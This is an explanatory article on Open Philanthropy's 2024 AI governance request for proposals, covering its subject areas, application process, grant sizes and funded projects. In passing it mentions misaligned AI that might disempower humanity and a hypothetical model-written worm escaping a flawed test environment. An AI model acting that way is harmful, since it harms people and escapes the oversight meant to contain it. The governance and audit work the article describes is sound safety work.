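# Open Philanthropy's 2024 request for proposals on AI governance

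## Who issued the call and what work it asked for

In July 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder in San Francisco, published a request for proposals (RFP) on AI governance. An RFP is a funder's public invitation to apply for money to do a stated kind of work. AI governance means the laws, policies, company practices, international agreements and technical tools that steer how people build and use AI. The RFP covered six subject areas and closed on 25 January 2026, after Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

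### The funder and its AI governance team

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and for most of its history Open Philanthropy operated as the foundation's "outsourced staff" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*). Other donors came later and accounted for about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, reflecting this shift towards many donors. By then it had directed more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

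Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, published a review of its work, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, around the end of 2020. He listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 and roughly estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. Many recipients were universities and think tanks, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Wilson Center and a governance group at Oxford. The grants funded research on how AI might develop, advocacy of a few goals the team had come to favour, training and advice to governments, and "field-building", which means finding and supporting capable people who want to work on the subject. Spending rose and fell with staff time and the opportunities the team happened to find. The 2024 call, which Berger describes as the team's first request for proposals, let applicants come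 to the team instead.

Muehlhauser also explained that the team found this field hard to fund because, for many policies, it did not know whether success would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" and illustrated its effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If it instead has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and the same 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, its expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

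That worry seems to have influenced the 2024 call. Five of the six subject area descriptions begin with "developing and vetting", and Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* states that a project could examine a current policy proposal and argue that it would be unwise to carry out.

### The launch and the reason for it

Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on the team, announced the call on 17 July 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources. Hazell (2024) wrote in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* that AI could bring enormous benefits under good governance, but could also cause catastrophic harm soon, "e.g. in the next 15 years". He said this harm could come from people deliberately misusing advanced systems, or from humanity losing control of powerful systems that act on their own.

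A footnote listed the extreme outcomes that concerned Open Philanthropy. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of people, might permanently disempower or extinguish humanity. AI might help create biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Technology might also advance so fast that it destabilised institutions and the balance of power between states, perhaps irreversibly. Open Philanthropy called these risks plausible but acknowledged that scientists still dispute their nature and extent.

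Good Ventures would fund many of the successful proposals. More than 20 other philanthropists had also asked to hear about promising projects, though each gave far less to the field.

### The six subject areas

Technical AI governance, the first area on the list, covers engineering that makes rules enforceable and technical questions that rule-makers need answered. Open Philanthropy's examples included tests of what AI models can do, security standards for developers, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and compute governance, which governs AI through the specialised chips that train and run it.

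One of the papers that Open Philanthropy named as a model of fundable research, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), shows what compute governance could involve. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions, and broad controls hurt American chip firms. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting part of the enforcement on the chip. A security module would block the chip from working unless it had valid, current firmware and an up-to-date operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. If smugglers diverted a chip to a forbidden buyer, the regulator could let the licence lapse. The same hardware could let a chip's user prove a claim, such as how much computation a training run had used,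 without handing over sensitive data.

Much of this technology already exists. Apple, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone. But commercial versions rarely withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and the report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to fix this. As an intermediate stage, it suggests chips that only show evidence of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit. Most of the development has to happen inside chip companies, so a philanthropic grant could pay for only part of it. The report mentions some parts that outside laboratories could develop, such as tamper-proof enclosures.

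Policy development, the second area, asked for government policies detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. A project might end in draft legislation or a plan for a new agency's powers. Muehlhauser's 2020 account opens with a precedent from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke apart in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and others, examined who would control the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to draft a bill with their staff. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Muehlhauser told the story only to show that technology governance can have large effects, and did not claim that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. Still, it shows why detail mattered to the team, because the senators had something they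 could turn into law within weeks.

A later AI proposal, which the call did not name, is similarly detailed. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggested that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. "Vetting" such a plan would mean asking how government keeps the certifiers honest when developers can choose among them, and whether the legal protection removes a useful pressure on developers. Policy of this kind attracts political suspicion, and a later version of the call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum.

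Under frontier company policy, Open Philanthropy sought practices that developers of the most capable general models could adopt voluntarily or be legally required to adopt. It mentioned incident reporting, outside audits and "if-then commitments". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published two months after the request's launch, explains if-then commitments through an example. A company sets a tripwire, in this case a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The company promises to release any model that reaches the tripwire only in settings where even a determined user reliably fails to extract that advice, and to store the model's weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both,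 it must not deploy or even keep the model, which in practice means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

This design is attractive because people can agree to it while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them soon gets protection soon, and a sceptic expects to do little beyond testing. The tripwire is hard to measure, though. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would have novices make a real weapon with a model's help, so testers use easier tasks and argue that a model that fails those is still far from the tripwire. A model may also do better with different prompts or extra tools than it did in the test, which is a reason to trigger the safeguards early.

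Voluntary commitments of this type have served as a prototype for law but, since the call opened, have proved weaker as a substitute for it. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, that eleven other companies followed with similar frameworks, and that legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that the burden of crossing a tripwire had given it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had done so. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, led the revision. Williams and Freund regard the competitive problem as real and conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, ought to push harder for regulation.

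The fourth area, international AI governance, dealt with the same competitive problem among states. Open Philanthropy wanted paths to broad multilateral governance and better cooperation among the most important states. A project could produce the terms of an agreement, a method for checking compliance or a programme of talks between governments. Existing efforts rely heavily on voluntary commitments and broadly worded principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty.

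Verification is a good example because an agreement between rivals is worth little without it. Suppose two governments agree to declare every training run above a set amount of computation, but neither trusts the other's declarations or will let foreign inspectors examine its models. Chips of the kind that Aarne, Fist and Withers describe could certify how much computation a run used while keeping the model and its data private. Inspectors would then only need to track who owns the chips and check for tampering. Few countries make the most advanced chips or the equipment used to produce them, so a small group could require the feature worldwide. Aarne later pursued the idea with James Petrie. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025), they see international governance as the area where such hardware would offer its most distinctive advantages. The obstacle, as mentioned, is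 that today's chips cannot resist an attack by a state.

The fifth area, law, covered liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI statutes. Open Philanthropy's model paper here was *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published online in *Lawfare*. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) asked what happens when an AI system injures someone and the victim sues. American tort law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care. Under negligence, the default standard, a developer pays only if it failed to take that care, and courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of failure. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took every precaution. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and hesitate to extend it.

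Their first example is a company that tests a powerful model by asking it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. A negligence claim looks plausible in this case. The claim is harder to make if a stranger uses a released model to write the worm, because the court must decide whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. States differ on such questions, as they have with gun manufacturers.

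The most serious limit of liability for catastrophic risk is that a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of damages gives a firm worth $10 billion no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore saw liability as a supplement to regulation. They proposed research on compulsory insurance for damages beyond a company's means, but noted that insurers usually cap what they will cover. They were also wary of bargains like the one Ball later proposed, because giving companies immunity for meeting a standard weakens their incentive to exceed it.

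Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Ramakrishnan has since moved further from that view. In the abstract of a June 2026 article, which The ALI Adviser published, he defends negligence as the best legal basis for liability suits but argues that fear of being sued discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. This objection matters especially in AI, where the public depends on the companies to discover many of the dangers.

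The last area, strategic analysis and threat modelling, produces knowledge about the problem and, unlike the others, need not produce a rule or mechanism. A threat model sets out, step by step, how a harm could come about. Researchers also study timelines (when AI might reach a given level of capability), takeoff speeds (how quickly it would move from there to far greater capability) and reference classes (groups of past cases used to make forecasts).

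Researchers can test the threat model behind the weapons example above without any dangerous AI. Its central assumption is that a lack of expert advice stops many would-be attackers. Researchers could give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks, chosen to resemble the hard parts of weapons work, and let only one group consult a human expert over a chat service. If the expert made little difference, an equally skilled AI model should make little difference either, and the case for costly safeguards would weaken. If the expert helped a great deal, researchers could use the chat records to see at which steps. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes similar experiments and reports that some were under way in 2024, though there were details the experimenters could not share publicly.

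Forecasts of AI timelines were directly useful to Open Philanthropy. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. By March 2025 Berger thought timelines had shortened and was asking whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster.

Muehlhauser describes field-building as a priority in its own right. The call included it as a type of project, training and mentorship, rather than as a seventh area. Applicants could propose such projects within any of the six areas.

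### The boundary at catastrophic risk

In all six areas, Open Philanthropy ruled out AI governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its reference point for scale was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It would also consider exceptional proposals outside the six areas, but only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk.

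The condition concerned the size of the possible harm, and the AI did not have to be highly general. Muehlhauser had earlier given the example of narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and start an unintended war. Applicants also did not have to share the team's outlook. Open Philanthropy thought knowing its views would improve an applicant's odds, but it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

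The call would cover a university group designing an outside audit of whether frontier AI companies could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing their model weights, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it to build weapons. It would not cover the same group designing an outside audit of whether recruitment software ranks applicants from ethnic minorities unfairly low, however common and serious that discrimination may be. Both projects are AI governance in the ordinary sense, and a regulator could adopt either audit procedure.

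The group might answer that auditors who learn their trade on recruitment software will later be better at auditing frontier models. In 2020 Muehlhauser had left room for such arguments, saying the team would fund work on immediate problems if it had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. The 2024 call was worded more strictly. An indirect benefit to the auditing profession would probably not count as "major relevance", so the group would do better to propose auditing a frontier company from the start.

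## How applications were made and judged, and how large grants were

Anyone could start an application to the AI governance call by filling in a short form, the expression of interest (EOI), and a conversation with staff came later. Open Philanthropy usually found its grantees by searching and networking, and it expected to fund very few people who approached it uninvited. Its investigations normally began with an hour's conversation between a staff member and a possible grantee, and it rarely asked for a formal proposal.

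Suppose the university group that wants to audit the protection of model weights consists of three researchers in Canada who have spent several years testing the computer security of hospitals, and that it wants $300,000 a year for two years.

### Who could apply

Open Philanthropy accepted applications from academics, nonprofits, companies and individuals in any country. Every grant had to pass legal checks, which took longer for organisations that US law does not recognise as charitable. Some countries also have their own rules on receiving foreign money, so a Canadian group, for example, might wait longer for payment than an American one.

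A company could receive money only for a specific project, and Open Philanthropy expected to make few such grants, for logistical reasons. People seeking funding for a degree, an unpaid internship or a career change had to use a separate programme for individuals. It was best for past grantees to contact the person who had handled their last request. Applicants could submit several expressions of interest, and one project could span several of the six subject areas, though Open Philanthropy advised people to focus on their strongest ideas.

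### The four types of proposal

Open Philanthropy described research projects in the most detail. They could be technical work, legal analysis, policy reports or summaries that made existing research easier to use. It expected the projects it chose to have many, but not necessarily all, of the following features. The project would address an open question that matters for catastrophic risk. Its scope would be realistic, which usually meant naming an audience, saying how firm the answers were likely to be and listing related questions it would not address. Its leader would have a record of good research and work at, or closely with, an established institution. Its results could have implications for strategy, company policy or government policy.

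For the last of these, Open Philanthropy suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications. The audit group easily passes this test. Legislators could require audits if trials showed that outsiders can judge a company's defences reliably, and would know not to rely on them if companies fooled the auditors.

Training and mentorship programmes could serve people entering the field, or officials and others who needed to understand advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's examples included the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship, which places technology specialists in the US government, and BlueDot Impact's course on AI governance. The stated standard was looser than for research. A programme needed at least a solid record of relevant work or a compelling case that it would help reduce catastrophic risk. The difference may have been small in practice,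 since staff considered both points in every application.

The emphasis on research and training matched most of Open Philanthropy's earlier spending on AI risk. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), Muehlhauser attributed that pattern to his team's uncertainty about the risks and how to reduce them.

Applications for general support, which an organisation may spend as it chooses, had to meet a higher standard because a whole organisation is harder to assess than one project. Applicants needed a record of relevant success, sound finances and a clear account of how the money would help. Their plans had to stay close to what they had already done well. Only nonprofits could receive general support, but Open Philanthropy counted university departments and laboratories as organisations. The Canadian group could therefore have asked for it, but since the group's past success is in hospitals,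 a project grant is the better choice.

The last type, "other projects", covered anything that did not fit elsewhere, such as conferences, rewards for finding security flaws, a database of AI incidents or a website that tracks companies' safety promises. Open Philanthropy thought these less likely to succeed by default. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, because it believed a new organisation should start with a focused mission and expand later, but it would consider one if a well-defined project needed it.

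These rules favoured people with a record and an institution behind them. Open Philanthropy reasoned that think tanks and academic laboratories can help to plan a project, carry it out and publicise the results. An independent researcher without a record could still succeed with a particularly well-scoped and promising project, and naming expert advisers would help. AI governance is a young field in which many capable people have had little time to build a record, so the preference probably kept some of them from receiving grants.

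### The expression of interest

Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants who already had a plan spend no more than an hour on the EOI. Staff judged applications "holistically", with no published weights or pass mark. They had six main criteria, and at the EOI stage they looked mostly at the first three: theory of change, track record and strategic judgment.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project would reduce catastrophic risk. The audit group's theory would be weak if the group promised only to raise awareness of model theft. A stronger plan would be to design an audit, test it at two companies, correct its faults and give the procedure to regulators who are considering security rules. Each budget item should then pay for one of those steps.

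To assess an applicant's track record, staff considered similar projects the applicant had managed and other signs of promise. The hospital work would count in the group's favour, although frontier AI companies face more capable attackers than hospitals usually do.

Strategic judgment meant making sensible decisions under uncertainty or time pressure. Open Philanthropy looked for "reasoning transparency", or showing what a conclusion rests on and how confident the applicant is in it. It also wanted applicants to be "scope sensitive", weighing problems in proportion to their size. The group could show both by explaining why it will concentrate on foreign intelligence services rather than ordinary criminals, and by admitting that it does not yet know whether any company will give it access. A one-hour form leaves little room for such explanations, so a track record that staff could check may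 have mattered more at this stage than later.

Open Philanthropy aimed to answer every EOI within three weeks, and most within one. It usually gave no feedback, because it expected many applications and wanted its staff to focus on the most promising. Applicants could therefore learn very little from a refusal. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy often turned down work it considered good because another funder was a better fit or the team had other priorities that quarter. Most of the guesses he had heard about the reasons for particular refusals were wrong. From October 2024, a shortage of staff time was another possible reason, as Open Philanthropy had raised the bar for both EOIs and full proposals.

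### The full proposal, the investigation and the payment

Applicants whose EOI succeeded usually filled in a full proposal form, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours. It again aimed to reply within three weeks. Staff examined the first three criteria more thoroughly and also considered project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale.

Under the project risks criterion, Open Philanthropy asked applicants how their work might fail or do harm, the same worry that Muehlhauser had called sign uncertainty. It judged applicants partly on whether they chose the risks that mattered, so it did not want a list of everything that could go wrong. The audit group should mention that a published audit could show thieves where a company is weak, and that a company might use a good result to deflect questions about the rest of its security. It can leave out minor risks, such as a report being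 a month late.

The cost-effectiveness criterion covered a project's budget and the burden it places on others, such as the time it takes from evaluators and collaborators. For example, a group proposing to audit a company should estimate the hours the company's security staff would spend on the audit, as well as its own salaries. The scale criterion concerned the size of the grant.

If a proposal passed, Open Philanthropy introduced the applicant to the staff member who would investigate it. The two could still change the plan and agreed on a final budget. Investigators also ask how an applicant would use grants of different sizes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The Canadian group might reply that half the money would pay for designing the audit but not for testing it at a company.

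An investigator who found the case for a grant strong wrote it up for senior leaders, who decided whether to give "conditional approval". Open Philanthropy then recommended the grant to a funder, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the funder ran its own legal checks. In practice, the leaders' decision was almost always final. Of the more than 3,500 grants Open Philanthropy had formally recommended across all its causes by early 2025, more than 99.5% went through.

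The table below sets out the stages. The figures for the first two come from the call, and the rest describe grants in general.

| Stage | Applicant's own time | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| EOI | Up to 1 hour | Up to 3 weeks; 1 week or less for most |
| Full proposal | 2–6 hours | Up to 3 weeks; much less for most |
| Investigation | 2–10 hours (early 2025 estimate); about 20 hours (later estimate) | 1–3 months |
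| Conditional approval | Usually none | 1–2 weeks |
| Formal approval and payment | An hour or more of paperwork | Median in 2024: 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities, 76 days for universities outside the US |

If both early replies took the full three weeks, the Canadian group would receive its money roughly five to seven months after sending the EOI, not counting the time it spent writing. An American charity would wait about three and a half to five and a half months. Open Philanthropy could investigate a small or urgent request in a week, but a large or complicated one could take more than nine months.

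Under the early 2025 estimate, the group would spend 5 to 17 hours on its application before the final paperwork. The later estimate for investigations raises that to between 23 and 27 hours. But Coefficient Giving notes that a proposal from an open call may go directly to conditional approval, which would save some of this time.

An applicant who got that far and was then rejected might have been paid for their work. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams would recommend a payment of up to $2,500 for the first 2–10 hours and up to $250 for each further hour, or at most $5,000 for 20 hours. The policy does not name the teams, so applicants to the AI governance call could not count on being paid.

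After the group received its grant, the investigator would probably check on its progress about every six months, by phone or with a short form. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports by default, but it does where the law requires them, typically for lobbying and for grants to individuals, companies and foreign organisations without US tax-exempt status.

### The size of grants

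For a first grant, Open Philanthropy typically preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, or about $200,000 to $4 million in total. The Canadian group's request for $600,000 is near the bottom of that range. An automatic summary posted under Hazell's announcement on launch day has the same annual figures, so the guidance dates from the start of the call.

The range was a preference, and Open Philanthropy set no maximum for any type of proposal. It could renew a grant on a larger scale once it had more evidence of success, or add a "top-up" before the first grant ran out if good evidence came early. For instance, the group might get money to hire more auditors in its second year if its first trial audit went well.

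Open Philanthropy expected projects that needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first, and suggested the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Founders Pledge, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Applicants could respond to the call if those funders rejected them. The threshold applied to each year's spending, so a two-year project costing $300,000 fell below it. One researcher's salary would often fall below it too, which gave institutions a further advantage. Open Philanthropy did not explain the threshold, but a likely reason is that even a small grant takes up an investigator's time.

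Open Philanthropy set no minimum or maximum number of grants and announced no total budget. It intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, every application that met its standard. By contrast, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on its 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

### The other donors

Applicants could let Open Philanthropy share their materials with the 20 or more other philanthropists it advised. Open Philanthropy expected these donors to give more than $50 million to the field in 2024. It said that giving permission made applicants "substantially more likely to be funded", but warned that the donors declined most of its recommendations and that each was typically interested in only a narrow part of the work.

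Both statements can be true because an applicant needs only one donor to agree. Suppose Good Ventures turns the audit group down, and Open Philanthropy recommends the project to five other donors, each of whom accepts one recommendation in five. The chance that all five decline is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the group has about a 67% chance of finding at least one donor. The chance would be lower if the donors tended to decline the same projects. Muehlhauser described a similar pattern, in which the donors declined most recommendations but the organisations Open Philanthropy wanted to help often found money.

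Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Muehlhauser urged groups doing this work to apply through the call anyway. He said that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it, and that his team had found too few strong projects to fund.

A policy group's influence can also depend on who funds it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of a group working on European policy, which benefits from having identifiably European funders. Many leading grantees also want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income, so a dollar from another funder can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

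How much difference the other donors made is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Muehlhauser that Good Ventures probably accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. On that view, a project that did not suit Good Ventures had poor prospects. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, including for his own team, but did not offer another. Habryka then accepted that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in AI governance.

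Berger's figure of about 15% from other donors in 2024, across all causes, is three times what Habryka's estimate implies. Habryka wanted to exclude gifts that donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that other donors' giving across all causes had more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million.

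### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Open Philanthropy used the call to appeal for more donors as well as more applicants. It described AI governance as "very funding-constrained" and warned that some proposals it liked would go unfunded. It estimated that philanthropists worried about catastrophic AI risk gave less than $200 million a year in total, while philanthropy had given about $10 billion to limiting climate change in 2022. It said it was hard to know how comparable the two figures were.

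ClimateWorks Foundation's *In Sharp Reversal, Climate Giving Flat in 2022* (2023) estimates climate giving at between $7.8 billion and $12.8 billion. The low end is at least 39 times Open Philanthropy's figure for AI. But in October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate giving in 2023 was about 20 times giving to AI safety and security in 2024. With climate giving at $9 billion to $15 billion, that implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI. Either AI giving had grown very quickly or the later estimate counted more kinds of work.

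AI risk received far less money than climate change on either estimate, but the comparison cannot show how much more the field could have used well. Foundations' climate money goes to large sectors such as clean electricity, forests and agriculture, while the call mainly funded research and training. Muehlhauser also had trouble finding strong right-of-centre projects, which suggests that at least one part of AI governance had more money available than good proposals to fund.

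## Grants that can be traced to the call

A few of Good Ventures' short grant pages mention how the application arrived. In *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025), for example, Good Ventures attributes the grant to "a request for proposals for projects related to the responsible governance of AI". The phrase doesn't include the call's title or date, but it almost certainly refers to the July 2024 call, which Berger described as the AI governance team's first request for proposals and which was still open when Carnegie received its grant.

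At least four grants carry this label. Together they come to about $1.8 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Award date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $443,732 over two years | April 2025 | Research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies |
| Speculative Technologies | $500,000 | Probably early 2025 | A 15-week AI safety leadership programme |
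| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | $615,000 | Probably early 2025 | Zero-knowledge proofs for secure AI audits |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | Probably early 2025 | Better enforcement of export controls on AI chips |

The last three amounts appear in Open Philanthropy's list of grants. The dates beside them are estimates based on where the grants appear in the list, which seems to be in date order. All three are near other grants from February and March 2025.

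### What the four grants pay for

Matt Sheehan leads the Carnegie project, which spans two of the call's subject areas, international governance and frontier company policy. These areas overlap in practice because an agreement between governments on advanced AI would mostly restrict a handful of companies. Whoever drafts its terms needs to know what those companies could comply with and how anyone would check that they had complied.

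Open Philanthropy had already supported Carnegie in March 2022. The funder's innovation policy programme had also given Speculative Technologies $750,000 over two years for Brains, a course that trains people to lead ambitious, coordinated research programmes. The new project belonged to a different team at Open Philanthropy, which may be why Speculative Technologies applied through the call rather than through its earlier contact.

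The new programme seems to apply a similar idea to AI safety. Good Ventures describes it only as a 15-week leadership training programme and does not give the number of participants, which makes its cost hard to judge. It would cost $25,000 per participant with 20 participants and $50,000 with ten. At the higher figure, it would need to have a considerably larger effect on what its graduates did next to be worth the money.

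The Illinois grant, the largest of the four, addresses a problem for any outside auditor of an AI company. Auditors normally need to see what they are auditing, but developers treat their data and model weights as trade secrets. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) argues that the obvious solution, hiring a third party everyone trusts, is rarely practical, because the third party would need access to the secrets, a deep understanding of how developers train models and security strong enough to prevent leaks. There is often no organisation that both the developer and its users trust.

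A zero-knowledge proof offers a way round this. It allows one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose a regulator wants to know how a secret model scores on a test of dangerous biological knowledge:

1. The developer publishes a "commitment" to the model's weights, which is a short code computed from them. The code does not give the weights away, but the developer cannot switch to different weights later and still match it.
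2. The regulator chooses the test, and the developer runs it in private.
3. The developer publishes the score together with a mathematical proof that a model matching the commitment produced it.
4. The regulator checks the proof without seeing any of the weights.

This would help prevent theft of the weights as well as keep them secret, since the auditor never holds a copy of the model. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it cannot show that the test was a good measure of danger. Nor does it show that the company's customers are using the same model, unless the company also proves that its answers to them came from the committed weights. Producing such proofs takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. The proofs also cannot cover much of what the Canadian group in the earlier example would examine, such as which employees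 can enter a server room, because it is not a calculation.

In the fourth project, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is studying how people and agencies now enforce the American restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips. Its launch announcement, *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, lists two tasks, finding the root causes of failures to comply and designing a stronger enforcement programme involving several US agencies and partner governments. Aarne, Fist and Withers had proposed moving part of the enforcement onto the chips themselves. The two approaches could complement each other, because secure chips would take years to develop and would not affect chips already sold, while better inspections could start sooner.

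The project's page, *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, presents the work as a way to protect American national competitiveness, whereas the call required major relevance to catastrophic risk. The connection is presumably compute governance, because a government that cannot tell where advanced chips go will struggle to enforce any rule that depends on counting them. But tighter controls might also sharpen the rivalry between the United States and China and make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Muehlhauser had described this kind of uncertainty about whether work will do good or harm in 2020, and Open Philanthropy evidently judged the project worth funding anyway.

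### Results so far

The funders have not published an account of what these four projects have achieved. Good Ventures' pages on Carnegie and Speculative Technologies describe the purpose of each grant but not its results. The Institute for Security and Technology said in its announcement that it would make recommendations, but did not include any.

This makes it hard to credit particular publications to the call. For example, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* is on the same subject as the Illinois grant, but it came out in April 2024, three months before the call opened, so the grant cannot have paid for it. Carnegie, a large think tank, publishes a lot on AI with money from many sources, so a paper on international governance that appeared after April 2025 would count as a result of its grant only if it acknowledged the grant or clearly belonged to Sheehan's project.

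### How the amounts compare with the stated range

Carnegie's grant comes to about $222,000 a year, near the bottom of the $200,000 to $2 million a year that Open Philanthropy preferred for a first grant. The range is only a rough guide here, because Carnegie had received money before, for other work.

The other three also look small by that standard. The University of Illinois grant would be less than a third of the range's maximum even if it were all spent in one year, and would come to $205,000 a year over three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's grant exceeds $200,000 a year only if the project lasts no more than about 14 months.

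One plausible explanation is the kind of work involved. Three of the grants pay for research projects and one for a training programme. A research project may need little more than a few salaries, and none of the four grants provides general support, which can cover a whole organisation's costs.

### Governance grants without the label

Grants with the label came through the call, but those without it may have come through the call or by another route. The grant pages include no explanation of when staff add the label. Several unlabelled grants from the same period closely resemble the work Open Philanthropy requested in the call.

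In November 2024, four months after the launch, the Tony Blair Institute received $636,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* (2024) lists the planned work as policy papers, roundtables and briefings, led by Jakob Mökander. The subject and the annual amount of $318,000 fit the call, and the date would fit an application sent soon after it opened. Similarly, the AI Standards Lab's $200,000 grant supports the development of standards and risk management frameworks, which could easily come under frontier company policy.

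An Oxford project comes closest to the Canadian group's idea. Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin of the Blavatnik School of Government received $264,666 over two years to study how to secure advanced AI systems against cyber theft, a topic listed in the call. But the grant comes to about $132,000 a year, and the call told applicants with projects of that size to try other funders first. They may have done so, or Open Philanthropy staff may have approached them, and the published description is consistent with either.

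The largest governance grants probably came from outside the call. In April 2025, the same month as Carnegie's award, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $11.5 million over two years in general support, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). That is more than six times the four labelled grants combined. The institute had also received support in April 2024, before the call existed, so the 2025 grant looks like an ordinary renewal. The RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation that had also received earlier support, was given $6 million to spend at its president's discretion. Open Philanthropy says Trevor Levin, of its AI governance team, recommended the gift.

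It is harder to tell whether the grant for Oxford's technical AI governance programme came from the call. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records about $5.4 million over four years, awarded in March 2025, for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. At roughly $1.4 million a year, the grant falls within the call's preferred range, and its subject has the same name as the first area on the call's list. However, Open Philanthropy preferred first grants of one or two years, and this one lasts four.

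Adding the grants to the Tony Blair Institute and the AI Standards Lab would raise the $1.8 million total by almost half, and including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as well would bring it to about eight times $1.8 million. None of these grants should be counted without evidence that it came from the call.

Open Philanthropy also ran a separate call through its capacity-building team, which supports people and groups that want to work on catastrophic risks. The label on grants from that call refers to "a request for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI". One grant of $22,450 went to AI Safety Hungary for seminars, career guidance and local fellowships. Another, of $26,675, went to Rutgers University for a paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on how quickly AI capabilities might advance.

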